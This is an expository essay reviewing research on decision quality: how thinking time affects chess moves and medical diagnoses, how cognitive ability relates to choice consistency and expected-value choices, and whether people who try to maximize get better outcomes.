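In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) studied 80,359 moves from tournament games between professional chess players rated at least 2500. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which often come from memory, and used the engine Stockfish to find the best move in every later position. Within a single game, each extra minute a player spent on a move was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of choosing the best one. They reached the same conclusion in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (2026). The news site Silicon Canals reports that the later sample had more than 215,000 moves and included fast games.

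Players choose how long to think, however, and they spend longer on harder positions, as online players do. Hard positions therefore produce both long thinking times and mistakes. In an invented example, a player faces 100 easy and 100 hard positions, and spends one minute on most of the easy ones and five minutes on most of the hard ones:

| Positions | Number given 1 minute | Number given 5 minutes | Best move found after 1 minute | Best move found after 5 minutes |
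|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 20 | 80% | 85% |
| Hard | 20 | 80 | 30% | 45% |
| All | 100 | 100 | 70% | 53% |

Thinking longer helps in both kinds of position, even though overall the player finds the best move 17 percentage points less often after five minutes than after one. If the player tossed a coin to choose between one and five minutes for each position, they would find the best move 55 per cent of the time after one minute and 65 per cent after five.

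Sunde and colleagues tried to allow for difficulty. They measured a position's complexity by how many possibilities Stockfish had to examine, and the closeness of the choice by the gap between the two best moves. After they adjusted for both, and for the time left on the clock, the fall was 1.6 points per minute instead of 2.3. But these measures describe difficulty for an engine, and a position may be more familiar to one grandmaster than to another. In the 2022 version, long thought also seemed especially unhelpful in complex positions, but that pattern reversed when they measured how much worse a move was than the best one, instead of whether it was the best.

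One explanation for the remaining link is a drift-diffusion model, in which a player adds up noisy evidence about the moves until it favours one of them strongly enough to stop. With clear evidence the player decides quickly and is usually right, but weak or conflicting evidence leads to slower decisions and more mistakes. Thinking still improves each decision in this model, but the player takes longest over the decisions where the evidence is least clear. In *Complex decisions*, a statement from LMU, his university in Munich, Sunde similarly interprets a long think as a possible sign that the player finds the position hard.

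Sunde and colleagues also found that, among moves that took equally long, players chose better when they had more time left, by about 0.6 percentage points for every ten minutes. They suggest this may be because players with more time feel less stress. Differences in how hard the positions were could also explain the result. A player who spends two minutes on a move with five minutes left is probably facing a harder position than one who does so with an hour left.

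### First thoughts and final choices in chess

A better test compares the same person's early and late choices in the same position, which keeps the difficulty constant. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, gave chess players tactical problems with a clear best move. They used chess software to evaluate the moves each player preferred at the start and at the end. Both experts and less skilled players preferred significantly better moves at the end, on both easy and difficult problems.

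This is evidence that experts benefit from checking their first thoughts. However, players who know they can reconsider may at first prefer a move they would not play if they had to decide at once. The experts' average rating was 2194, so the result may not apply to grandmasters.

*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* tested ten masters (average rating 2506), 14 experts (2227) and ten advanced players (1659). Each player had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list others and four more minutes to make a final choice. Average move quality rose from 3.05 to 3.36 on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts and advanced players improved but the masters did not, which is what the recognition view predicts. The masters' average of 3.75 left them room to improve.

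The groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved (p = 0.07). With ten masters and four positions, the experiment could easily have missed a gain as large as the average for the whole sample. Players may also have been reluctant to change a move because they had already written it down.

Average scores reported by Raab and colleagues, who used the same test, suggest that weaker players benefit from more time. Experts' ratings of the moves rose from 2.32 after 15 seconds to 2.93 after the extra time, about twice the improvement in the original study. These averages do not fit well with Raab and colleagues' conclusion that weaker players' quick choices were no worse than their considered ones. However, the researchers found no significant effects when they analysed the size of the improvement, and players took the test online, where they could have consulted a chess engine despite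 instructions not to.

Evidence from complete games suggests that the strongest players benefit too. In 2003, Chabris and Hearst compared grandmasters' errors in fast and slow games, and Sunde and colleagues cite their work as evidence that more time improves play. In such a comparison, the event's rules set the time limit, so players do not get more time because a position is hard. But players may take fast games less seriously or choose different openings in them.

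Silicon Canals describes a 2026 study in which 20 chess grandmasters, including seven world champions, were more likely to blunder under serious time pressure. Players often run short of time because the game has been difficult, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of difficulty. The site also reports that extra time improved play in Salant and Spenkuch's study of about 200 million online moves, and that it sometimes helped masters more than it helped less experienced players.

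Masters could benefit from more time over a whole game even if they gained nothing from it in the four test positions. They may need only a few seconds for most moves, but occasionally face a position in which a quick move loses. With a longer time limit, they can save time for those positions, which is the skill the allocation view emphasizes.

### Telling doctors to slow down

Many researchers blame doctors' diagnostic errors on fast, intuitive reasoning and advise them to slow down. Sherbino and colleagues (2012) and Norman and colleagues (2014) found that doctors who diagnosed cases quickly were right at least as often as those who took longer. This could simply mean that better diagnosticians work faster.

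*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) therefore compared each doctor's correct and incorrect diagnoses. In the study, 117 internal medicine residents diagnosed eight written cases. To tempt them into repeating an earlier diagnosis, the researchers first had them read about patients who resembled those in a randomly assigned half of the cases but had different diseases. This did not work, so the main result concerns the time residents chose to take, which was not randomly assigned.

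Adjusted for case length, residents' average time was 115 seconds when they were right and 129 when they were wrong. Differences between cases, but not between residents, can explain this gap. Staal and colleagues doubt that case difficulty explains all of it, because the residents were poor judges of their own performance. Those with higher average confidence were hardly more accurate than the others.

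But other results from the experiment suggest that residents knew which cases were hard, even if they were overconfident in general. They were about 12 percentage points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones, and rated the cases they got right about 9 points less complex on a 100-point scale. They gave these ratings before they learned which diagnoses were correct.

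Trials in which some doctors are told to slow down avoid this problem. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes several. Residents whom Norman's group encouraged to slow down spent longer on the cases but were no more accurate. In another trial, emergency physicians and residents did no better when they worked slowly and without interruptions. In a third, a slow-down strategy did not help trainees or senior doctors on cases designed to mislead them. Most research of this kind uses trainees and written or simulated cases, so the results may not hold for experienced doctors with real patients.

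More specific instructions sometimes help. Mamede and colleagues had residents and medical students diagnose cases under conditions that encouraged deliberation. The residents became more accurate on complex cases, but the students became less accurate. In another of Mamede's studies, careful reflection reduced the errors residents made when a case reminded them of a recent one. Hartigan and colleagues suggest that reflection may work only for people with enough background knowledge. They also point out that the residents in the first study may have benefited only from the extra time.

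### What further thought can add

The results from chess and medicine are easier to reconcile if extra time helps mainly when thinking can produce new information. A chess player can imagine a move, find a reply that refutes it and try another. Each step reveals something the player did not know at first. A doctor who has read a case already has all the facts it contains. More thought can help the doctor recognize a known disease that they overlooked, but it cannot supply knowledge they lack.

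A similar contrast exists within chess between tactical positions, which depend on short sequences of moves that a player can work out, and strategic ones, which depend more on long-term plans. Medvegy and colleagues found that extra time significantly improved players' choices in tactical positions but not in strategic ones. In Raab and colleagues' sample, average move quality rose by 0.89 points in tactical positions and 0.34 in strategic ones. Both experiments used the same two tactical and two strategic positions, so their results may agree because of those particular positions.

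Expertise may also matter more than analysis in judgments that people cannot easily break into steps. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) reports two experiments on such judgments, one about basketball and one about telling real designer handbags from fakes. In both, intuition compared more favorably with analysis among people with more expertise.

In a real consultation, a doctor with more time can ask another question or order another test, much as a chess player with more time can examine another move. Trials with written cases do not measure this benefit, so they are weak evidence that doctors would do equally well with shorter appointments.

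### An experiment to separate the views

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to randomly assign thinking time to players of different strengths in both easy and hard positions. According to *Knowledge structures and decision making in chess*, some have argued that time pressure harms experts' decisions less than weaker players' because experts' greater knowledge comes to mind automatically. Researchers had not fully tested the assumption behind this argument, that knowledge comes to mind in much the same way when players choose a move as when they memorize a position.

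Researchers could test whether extra time improves decisions at each skill level by giving club players, masters and grandmasters 15 seconds, one minute or five minutes, chosen at random, for each of many chess positions. Using a new position each time would prevent an early choice from influencing a later one. Researchers would have to judge difficulty separately for each level, perhaps by how often other players of the same rating miss the best move when they have little time. Otherwise, if grandmasters did no better with more time, researchers might conclude that they don't need to think, when the positions were simply easy for them. Players would also have to use the time they were given. In the four-in-a-row experiment, players did not play better with longer limits, but they used only a fraction of the time allowed.

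| View | What extra time should do |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Help grandmasters little, because their first ideas are already good, and help weaker players more |
| Search | Help players at every level, and the strongest at least as much as the others, especially where the best move requires long calculation |
| Allocation | Help most where the choice is important and uncertain for that player, and help more if players can divide the time between positions themselves |
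| Simple heuristics | Help least where outcomes are hard to predict, and sometimes lead skilled players to replace a good first choice with a worse one |

The most informative result would be how much grandmasters improve with more time in positions that are hard for them. A large gain would favour the search view, while no gain would favour the recognition view. The allocation view is compatible with either result, so it needs a separate test. Some players could get 30 minutes to divide freely among ten positions, while others get exactly three minutes for each. If skill includes knowing which positions need more thought, dividing the time freely should help grandmasters more than club players.

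A medical version could give two groups of doctors two extra minutes, one with the same written facts and the other with the option to request further findings. If only the second group became more accurate, that would suggest that doctors need the extra time to gather information, not to think longer about what they already know.

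## Does cognitive ability bring choices closer to maximization?

Researchers can score decisions in chess and diagnosis against a correct answer, such as the best move or the patient's actual disease. Many everyday choices have no correct answer. If one person takes a sure $275 and another takes a 20 per cent chance of $900, each may be choosing what they want. Studies of whether people with more cognitive ability choose better have therefore relied on three other standards.

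Choice consistency is how closely a person's choices fit a single stable ranking of outcomes. Agreement with expected value means picking the option with the highest average payoff, where each possible payoff is weighted by its probability. The gamble above is worth $180 by this standard, so the sure $275 is better. Freedom from bias means that irrelevant details, such as the wording of a question, don't change a person's answer. A person can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. For example, someone who always refuses to gamble is consistent but often gives up a higher expected value.

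### An index of consistency

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) measured consistency with 25 choices about money. In each one, a person divided points between two accounts, and points in one account usually cost more than points in the other. The computer then paid out one account, chosen at random with equal chances. Putting everything in the cheaper account gives the highest expected payoff, and dividing the points equally removes all risk. A cautious person and a bold one can therefore choose differently without either making a mistake.

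Two choices can still contradict each other, as in this invented example with a blue and a red account:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Money to spend | 100 | 80 |
| Price of a blue point | 1 | 1 |
| Price of a red point | 2 | 1 |
| Points chosen | 44 blue, 28 red | 70 blue, 10 red |
| Price of the points chosen the other time | 90 | 72 |

In the first choice, the person could have bought 70 blue and 10 red points for 90 and spent the remaining 10 on more points. Choosing 44 blue and 28 red instead implies that they preferred that combination. In the second choice, they could have bought 44 blue and 28 red with money left over, but they chose 70 blue and 10 red. No stable ranking in which more points are better could produce both choices.

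The index measures how serious such contradictions are by shrinking every budget by the same proportion until they disappear. If both budgets here shrink by 10 per cent, to 90 and 72, the person can only just afford the rejected combination each time, and the choices no longer imply a strict preference in both directions. The index is therefore 0.90. In general, a choice x<sub>i</sub> at prices p<sub>i</sub> counts as preferred to another choice x<sub>j</sub> if

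e(p<sub>i</sub> · x<sub>i</sub>) ≥ p<sub>i</sub> · x<sub>j</sub>

where p · x is the total price of the points. The index is the largest e, between 0 and 1, at which the preferences contain no contradiction. Contradictions can also run through several choices, as when a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

A score of 1 means that a person's choices fit some stable ranking, but the ranking may not be sensible. A person who puts every point in the blue account scores 1, even though this means buying the more expensive points about half the time. Since both accounts are equally likely to pay out, putting the same number of points in the cheaper account would give the same chance of the same payout and leave money over. Choi and colleagues therefore calculated a stricter index, which treats each person as having also made every choice with the colours swapped. Anyone who puts more points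 in the more expensive account scores below 1 on this index, because their actual choices are inconsistent with the swapped ones.

### Education, wealth and reflection

The participants were 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Their consistency index averaged 0.881, which means their budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions in their choices. The stricter index averaged 0.733. People with less education scored 2.6 percentage points lower than those with more, people with low incomes 3.3 points lower than those with high incomes, and older people 5.1 points lower than younger ones.

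Consistency was also related to wealth. Households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth than others with similar income and education when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher. The estimate changed little when Choi and colleagues also accounted for past income, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness. But it comes from only about 500 households, and nobody has tested whether making people more consistent makes them richer. The two may be related because people who take care over a tedious questionnaire also take care of their savings.

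Education and wealth are only rough signs of cognitive ability. The Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three arithmetic puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, is a more direct measure. Among the 467 participants who took it, scores had a correlation of 0.19 with the consistency index. If both measures follow normal curves, then of two randomly chosen people, the one with the higher test score is also the more consistent about 56 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Three questions measure ability crudely, so the correlation between ability and consistency is probably stronger than this.

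Even highly educated groups are not fully consistent. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, the index averaged 0.954, and about a third scored 0.95 or below. The participants made 50 choices instead of 25, which gave them more chances to contradict themselves.

### Risk, patience and error

In *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) gave a standard intelligence test to about 1,000 trainee truck drivers at an American company. The trainees then made a series of choices between a lottery and a fixed payment that rose from one choice to the next. Anyone who prefers a fixed payment to the lottery should also prefer every larger payment, so switching back to the lottery is inconsistent. Trainees in the top quarter on the intelligence test were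 about 25 per cent more likely to be consistent than those in the bottom quarter. The top quarter were also about 15 per cent more likely to be consistent in similar choices between smaller early payments and larger later ones.

The higher scorers were also more patient and more willing to accept gambles whose expected value exceeded the fixed payment. When losses were possible, they were more likely to accept a small certain loss to avoid a gamble with a larger expected loss. Average intelligence was highest among trainees who nearly followed expected value but were slightly cautious, and lower among those who took either fewer or more risks.

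Dohmen, Falk and colleagues reported in 2010 that German adults with higher cognitive ability were more patient and more willing to take risks. They later reviewed the research and concluded that cognitive ability is associated with risk taking in various contexts.

These results could mean that ability changes what people want, or that it only reduces mistakes. Burks and colleagues suggest that people perceive the value of complicated options less clearly than the value of simple ones, and tend to avoid options they can't judge clearly. If people with less ability have more trouble judging a lottery or a distant payment, they will choose it less often. The meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022) favours a simpler explanation, that people with less ability make more errors, which researchers mistake for risk preferences.

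Random errors can look like a preference for or against risk, depending on how researchers build their lists of choices. Suppose a list has ten choices and the lottery has the higher expected value in eight. Someone who always follows expected value takes the lottery eight times. Someone with the same goal who chooses at random on four of the ten takes it 6.8 times on average, and so looks more cautious. If the lottery is better in only two of the ten, the same errors raise the average from 2 to 3.2, and the person looks bolder. Among the truck drivers, scores were highest for those who chose close to expected value and lower on both sides, as one would expect if errors were at least part of the explanation.

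Higher scorers also did better at work. More than half of the trainees left within a year, even though they then had to repay the cost of their training, but those with higher intelligence scores tended to stay longer. Scores on a separate planning test strongly predicted how long trainees stayed, and the effect of intelligence shrank once Burks and colleagues took planning into account. Part of the higher scorers' advantage may therefore come from thinking ahead about whether the job would suit them.

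### More considerations, few calculations

Cokely and Kelley (2009), in *Cognitive abilities and superior decision making under risk*, tested whether people with more cognitive ability calculate expected value, which is the obvious way to follow it. They gave 80 American students 40 choices between a guaranteed amount and a gamble, using imaginary money. Right after each choice, the students reported every thought they could remember.

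On average, 72 per cent of the students' choices agreed with expected value. Agreement correlated at 0.27 with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test and at 0.28 with numeracy, the ability to understand and convert probabilities. These correlations are slightly stronger than the 0.22 between cognitive ability and accuracy among forecasters. Students with high working memory, the capacity to hold and use information in mind, followed expected value in 79 per cent of their choices, compared with 70 per cent for those with low working memory.

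Only three students regularly calculated or estimated expected values. The reports contained 198 remarks of that kind and about 3,600 simpler considerations, such as noticing that a probability was low or that one prize was much bigger than the other. Offered a choice between a sure $275 and a 20 per cent chance of $900, one student with low ability scores took the gamble because it offered more money. A student with high scores chose the sure amount, which has the higher expected value, without multiplying anything. This student thought that a 20 per cent chance was unlikely to succeed and that $900 was not so much compared with a certain $275.

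Students in the top quarter for following expected value mentioned 1.78 considerations per choice, compared with 0.94 in the bottom quarter. Students with more ability also mentioned more considerations, so by this measure they searched more in this task. Once Cokely and Kelley accounted for the number of considerations, ability no longer predicted the students' choices.

The result does not fit the priority heuristic, a well-known simple rule developed by Gigerenzer and two colleagues. People using it compare the smallest possible gains first, then their probabilities and then the largest gains, and stop at the first clear difference. The heuristic predicted the majority's choice in 45 per cent of the problems, no better than chance, while expected value predicted it in 83 per cent. Cokely and Kelley still warn that better decision makers do not always search more. In other tasks, such as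 Bröder's share-trading game, better decision makers search less when that works better.

It is also unclear whether the extra considerations caused the better choices. Students who mentioned more of them took longer to choose, so they may have been more interested in the task. A student who multiplies quickly may also remember only that one option looked better, not the calculation.

In 2023, Michael Schirner and colleagues reported that people with higher intelligence scores were faster on easy problems and slower on hard ones. Weiner, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students*, interpret this finding as a sign that knowing when to slow down predicts better performance, which would support the allocation view. But people with lower scores may also answer hard problems quickly because they have given up, in which case more time would not help them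 much.

### Biases that ability does not remove

Keith Stanovich and Richard West, in articles published in 2000 and 2008, compared students' scores on general ability tests with their performance on many reasoning tasks. Students with more ability did clearly better on some tasks, such as judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of whether it is true. They were better at rejecting arguments like "All fish can swim, trout can swim, therefore trout are fish." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since dogs can swim too.

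On other tasks, ability made almost no difference. Anchoring is the tendency for an arbitrary number to influence an estimate. For example, people who are first asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres will usually give a higher estimate of its length than people asked whether it is longer than 500. Stanovich and West found that students with high scores were about as susceptible to anchoring as those with low scores when each student saw only one of the numbers.

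They explained the difference by what a person must do to avoid each bias. Ability helps someone who notices that their first answer may be wrong and knows a rule for correcting it. In the argument about trout, the instruction to judge only the logic is a warning. A person who sees a single anchor gets no warning and has no second answer to compare with the first.

The evidence of no difference is weaker here than it looks. When each person sees only one version of a problem, researchers can't measure how biased that person is. They have to compare the gap between the two versions among high scorers with the same gap among low scorers, which takes far more people than a simple correlation to detect an effect of the same size. University students also vary less in ability than the general population does. Some findings do show a difference. Cokely and Kelley describe research by Ellen Peters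 and colleagues in which people with high numeracy were less influenced by how a number was presented, because they readily turned "74 per cent correct" into "26 per cent incorrect".

### Chess masters and the centipede game

Chess players are a natural group in which to test whether expertise brings choices closer to a theoretical ideal, because they practise working out what an opponent will do. Economists have tested them with the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop the game or pass. A player who stops gets the larger share of the money, but the total doubles each time someone passes. These are the payoffs in one version:

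| Decision | Player who decides | First player's payoff after a stop | Second player's payoff after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Second | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | First | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Second | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | First | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Second | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | | $256 | $64 |

Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, starting from the last decision. At the sixth decision, the second player gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, so that player should stop. The first player, expecting this, should stop at the fifth decision and take $64 instead of $32. The same reasoning applies at every earlier decision, so the first player should stop at once and take $4, although both players would earn far more if they kept passing.

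Few ordinary people stop at once in the centipede game, but Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, found that 69 per cent of highly ranked chess players did, including every grandmaster. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, repeated the experiment with 102 pairs of players at two American tournaments, but only 3.9 per cent stopped at once, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first did.

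Levitt and colleagues also had the same people play a game that tests backward induction more directly. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins. A player who reaches 90 can always win, because the opponent must then leave a total between 91 and 99. The same logic applies to 80, 70 and every earlier multiple of 10, so the second player can win by bringing the total to the next multiple of 10 on every turn.

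In 57 per cent of pairs, a player reached 10 and made no mistakes afterwards. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on to 89, and only 13 per cent of pairs solved the game at the first move. Both versions require the same reasoning, but the pattern is easier to spot in the first because the winning totals are round numbers. Grandmasters solved this easier version at their first opportunity only half the time. Their skill at looking ahead in chess carried over only partly, as one would expect if it depends heavily on knowledge of chess positions.

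Fifteen people played both versions perfectly. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped immediately. Failing to stop immediately is therefore poor evidence that someone cannot reason backwards.

Stopping at once doesn't necessarily earn the most money either. A first player who passes and plans to stop at the third decision earns $2 if the opponent stops in between and $16 otherwise. On average, this is better than taking $4 at the start unless the opponent's chance of stopping is above six in seven. In Levitt and colleagues' experiment, only about 10 per cent of games ended at the second decision, and first players who passed at the start earned $44.85 on average. The grandmasters who passed earned more than they would have by following the theoretical solution and stopping at once.

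The players in the two experiments may have had different expectations of their opponents. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's chess players stopped less often against students, which suggests that such expectations matter. Levitt and colleagues note that tournament players often cooperate by agreeing to draws or sharing prize money, but this doesn't explain why players in the earlier experiment behaved so differently. Concern for the other player also seems to matter, since 37 per cent of those who reached the final decision passed, even though doing so was certain to lose them $64.

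### Tests that could settle the question

Researchers could remove the uncertainty about opponents by having chess players play the centipede game against a computer program and telling them how likely the program is to stop at each point. Each decision would then have a choice that maximizes the player's expected earnings, and no other person would gain or lose money. If grandmasters made that choice more often than equally intelligent people who don't play chess, their expertise would have helped them maximize outside chess.

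The most useful step for research on cognitive ability would be to give the same people every type of task, with real money, and repeat each choice on another day. People who are cautious by preference should refuse the same gambles both times, while people who make random errors should often change their answers. Repeating the choices would also show whether consistency is one general skill. In the Dutch panel, 624 people also took part in a separate risk experiment that estimated how often they chose at random. People who chose at random less often scored only slightly higher on the consistency index (a correlation of 0.18). If people's scores on each measure stayed similar when they repeated it, but the two measures still correlated weakly, they would be measuring different skills. If scores on both changed a lot, neither measure would be reliable enough to judge individuals.

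Researchers could test whether examining more considerations improves choices by randomly assigning some people to write down several reasons for and against each option before deciding. If people with more cognitive ability choose better because they search more widely, this exercise should help people with less ability the most. If people with less ability wrote down as many reasons as those with more ability but still chose worse, the difference would have to lie in which reasons people think of or how they weigh them.

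## Do people who search for the best option get it?

Some people say they always look for the best option, while others say they settle for one that is good enough. If exhaustive search led to the best outcomes, the first group should find better jobs, make fewer costly mistakes and predict events more accurately. Studies of these outcomes disagree, partly because the usual questionnaire measures several other things besides wanting the best option.

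### The Maximization Scale

Herbert Simon thought that people in general satisfice. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, proposed instead that some people do and others try to maximize. To tell them apart, they developed the Maximization Scale, a list of 13 statements that people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The statements fall into three groups, which later researchers named as follows:

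| Group | Statements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High standards | 3 | "I never settle for second best" |
| Alternative search | 6 | Checking other radio stations even when the current one is fairly good; looking out for better jobs |
| Decision difficulty | 4 | Struggling to choose a gift for a friend; writing several drafts of simple letters |

Schwartz and his co-authors averaged all 13 ratings into one score. They called high scorers maximizers and low scorers satisficers. Among 1,747 students and other adults, the median score was 3.85.

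A single score can put people in the wrong group. Suppose someone agrees completely with the two statements about having the highest standards and never settling for second best. But they seldom compare alternatives and they decide easily, so they rate the other 11 statements at 2. They score 2.8 and count as a satisficer. Someone with low standards who rates the two statements about standards at 2 and the other 11 at 5 scores 4.5 and counts as a maximizer.

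High scorers felt more regret (a correlation of 0.52), were more depressed (0.34) and were less happy (−0.25). These correlations do not show that high scorers chose badly, since a person can be unhappy with a good choice.

### Better pay and less satisfaction

In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) compared students' scores on the scale with the jobs they found. In November 2001, 548 final-year students at 11 colleges and universities rated 11 statements from the scale. They answered more questions in February and May 2002, as they applied for jobs and accepted offers. The higher-scoring half accepted jobs paying an average of $44,515 a year, compared with $37,085 for the other half, though the salary analysis covers only about 120 people. If salaries in both halves were normally distributed, a randomly chosen high scorer would earn more than a randomly chosen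 low scorer about 65 per cent of the time.

The $7,430 gap does not account for other differences between high and low scorers. High scorers were more likely to be men and to attend a top-ranked university, and both men and students at top-ranked universities tended to get higher pay. After Iyengar and her co-authors adjusted for these differences, and for age, subject and grades, each extra point on the nine-point scale went with $2,630 more in salary. By a rough calculation, that would put the high- and low-scoring halves about $4,500 apart.

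High scorers also planned a wider search, except at the 15 top-ranked universities. Elsewhere, the typical high scorer expected to apply for 20 jobs and the typical low scorer for 10. High scorers did not receive significantly more interviews or offers, so a wider choice of offers is unlikely to explain their higher pay. If ten more applications did raise a salary by $4,500 a year and took five hours each, they would be well worth the effort.

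High scorers' use of outside information explains part of the link between score and salary. They relied more on career services, company rankings, family advice and comparisons with other students, and the link shrank by about a quarter when Iyengar and colleagues accounted for this. These sources may have helped students find well-paid jobs, or persuaded them to give pay more weight.

The students rated the statements before most of them had any offers, so higher pay did not cause their higher scores. Students who expected employers to want them might still have aimed higher. Scores were not significantly related to grades, which counts against this explanation, but employers also look for qualities that grades do not measure.

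Despite their higher pay, high scorers were less satisfied with the jobs they accepted, rating them 7.02 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.58 for low scorers. They also felt worse throughout the search. They fantasized more about other jobs and more often wished they had pursued more options. These two tendencies together accounted for about half of the link between higher scores and lower satisfaction.

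Alternatively, their jobs may have been worse in other ways. The study did not measure working conditions, colleagues or chances of promotion. People who want the best job may concentrate on salary because it is easy to compare, and neglect features that matter as much. Lower satisfaction would then be a fair judgment of the job. However, the students had not yet started work, so they could only guess what their jobs would be like.

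### Bad outcomes in everyday life

Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2007), in *Maximizers versus satisficers*, studied a much wider range of decisions. They recruited 360 people around Pittsburgh and asked which of 41 bad events had happened to them, from throwing out food they had bought to spending a night in jail. Rarer events counted for more. For most events, people got credit for avoiding one only if they could have experienced it. For example, only people with a driving licence could get credit for not losing it. Participants also took six tests of decision-making competence, which covered skills such as ignoring money already spent and giving consistent probabilities.

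*Maximizers versus satisficers* found that people with higher scores on the Maximization Scale had worse outcomes (a correlation of −0.26) and did worse on competence tests (−0.21). The correlation with outcomes weakened to −0.13 after adjustment for competence, age, education, social background and other decision-making habits.

Because people reported their own outcomes, some of the link may come from differences in what they remember. High scorers are more prone to regret, and people who dwell on past mistakes may remember more of them. Cause and effect could also run the other way. Parker and colleagues suggest that people who have had bad experiences, or who know they decide badly, may try harder to find the best option. Poorer people scored higher on the scale, and they face greater risks with fewer resources.

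It is also doubtful that the high scorers searched exhaustively. They were more likely than others to say they put off decisions (0.37) and made them on the spur of the moment (0.31), but no more likely to say they decided rationally. People who postpone a decision may end up making it in a hurry. If so, the high scorers' bad outcomes could result from too little search.

Polman (2010) measured behaviour directly in an experiment where people drew cards from four decks to win money, as described in *Maximizing as a predictor of job satisfaction and performance* (Giacopelli, Simpson and colleagues, 2013). High scorers switched decks more often than low scorers, so they were more likely to draw from the bad ones. Polman also found that high scorers reported more good events in their lives as well as more bad ones, so a list of only bad events would miss half of this pattern.

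In the card game, players can learn about a deck only by risking money on it, whereas job seekers can read an advertisement and ignore it. This difference could explain the conflicting results, because comparing many options should work better when people can examine bad ones without suffering the consequences. The studies also differed in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

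### Predicting the World Cup

Jain, Bearden and Filipowicz (2013), in *Do maximizers predict better than satisficers?*, compared the forecasts of maximizers and satisficers, whom they identified by questionnaire. According to CBS News, they asked 1,110 people how likely each of 20 teams was to reach the last 16 of the 2010 football World Cup, and asked another 511 to make hypothetical bets on ten teams. The satisficers predicted better.

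The World Cup result may differ from that of the forecasting tournaments because the researchers measured different things. The tournament researchers recorded what people did, and found that those who followed the news and returned often to a question were more accurate. The World Cup researchers classified people by their answers to a questionnaire, and someone who says they always want the best does not necessarily read more about football before making a forecast.

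Jain and colleagues also studied overconfidence, which makes forecasts worse however much information a person has. If a team has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the last 16, a forecaster who says 70 per cent has an expected Brier score of 0.42. One who says 90 per cent has an expected score of 0.50, which is no better than always answering 50 per cent.

### Separating the goal from the strategy

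By 2016, researchers had published 11 questionnaires on maximizing, many with different definitions of it. Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, reviewed them and proposed that maximizing has two parts: the goal of choosing the best option and the strategy of seeking and comparing alternatives. They regard regret and difficulty deciding as possible causes or results of maximizing, not parts of it.

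Cheek and Schwartz also distinguish wanting the best from having high standards. A buyer who has a very high standard and takes the first flat that meets it is still a satisficer, but one with a high reservation value in the terms of the stopping rule. Another buyer may want the best washing machine and order the one with the highest rating in a consumer magazine. Cheek and Schwartz would not call this buyer a maximizer either, because the buyer has the goal but does not use the strategy.

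Later questionnaires gave different results when researchers measured each part alone. In 2008, Nenkov and colleagues analysed answers from more than 5,000 people and produced a shorter version of the original scale with separate scores. That same year, Diab and colleagues published a scale that mainly measures high standards. In 2012, Turner and colleagues published one that measures search and difficulty separately. The table summarizes their results, as Cheek and Schwartz report them.

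| Part measured | Nenkov and colleagues | Other scales |
|---|---|---|
| High standards | More regret, but no link with happiness, life satisfaction or depression | Diab and colleagues: more regret, no link with life satisfaction |
| Alternative search | More regret, lower life satisfaction | Turner and colleagues: no link with happiness or optimism |
| Decision difficulty | More regret, lower life satisfaction, more depression | Turner and colleagues: less happiness and optimism |

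High standards alone do not seem to make people unhappy. Difficulty deciding has the most consistent link with unhappiness, and the results for search are mixed. In Nenkov and colleagues' data, people with high standards also tended to enjoy thinking more.

In an experiment, Ma and Roese encouraged people to compare options and aim for the best. This made them more dissatisfied with the products they chose and more likely to return or exchange them. The result suggests that trying to maximize can cause dissatisfaction, but it isn't evidence that people chose worse products.

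Fewer studies have examined decision quality with separate measures. Giacopelli and colleagues tested how well three of the questionnaires predicted job performance, income and other outcomes. The results depended on the questionnaire, and none was a particularly strong predictor compared with traits such as conscientiousness. The pay gap among the graduates may therefore not apply to workers in general.

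### Capable people who aim high

These studies provide little evidence that more capable people are more likely to maximize. Scores on the scale had a slight positive correlation with attending a top-ranked university (0.10), no significant relation to grades, and negative correlations with education (−0.16) and decision-making competence (−0.21). None of these directly measures cognitive ability.

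Capable people might still be better at finding the best option when they want it. Cheek and Schwartz call this maximization ability and suggest that it depends on decision-making competence and working memory, as well as on the number of options and the time available. They predict that people who want the best option and compare many alternatives, but lack the ability to find it, will be the least happy.

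Parker and his co-authors found no significant difference between more and less competent people in how strongly maximizing scores were linked to bad outcomes, though competent people had better outcomes overall. This result is weak evidence about people who aim high and search selectively, because many of them would score as satisficers on the scale.

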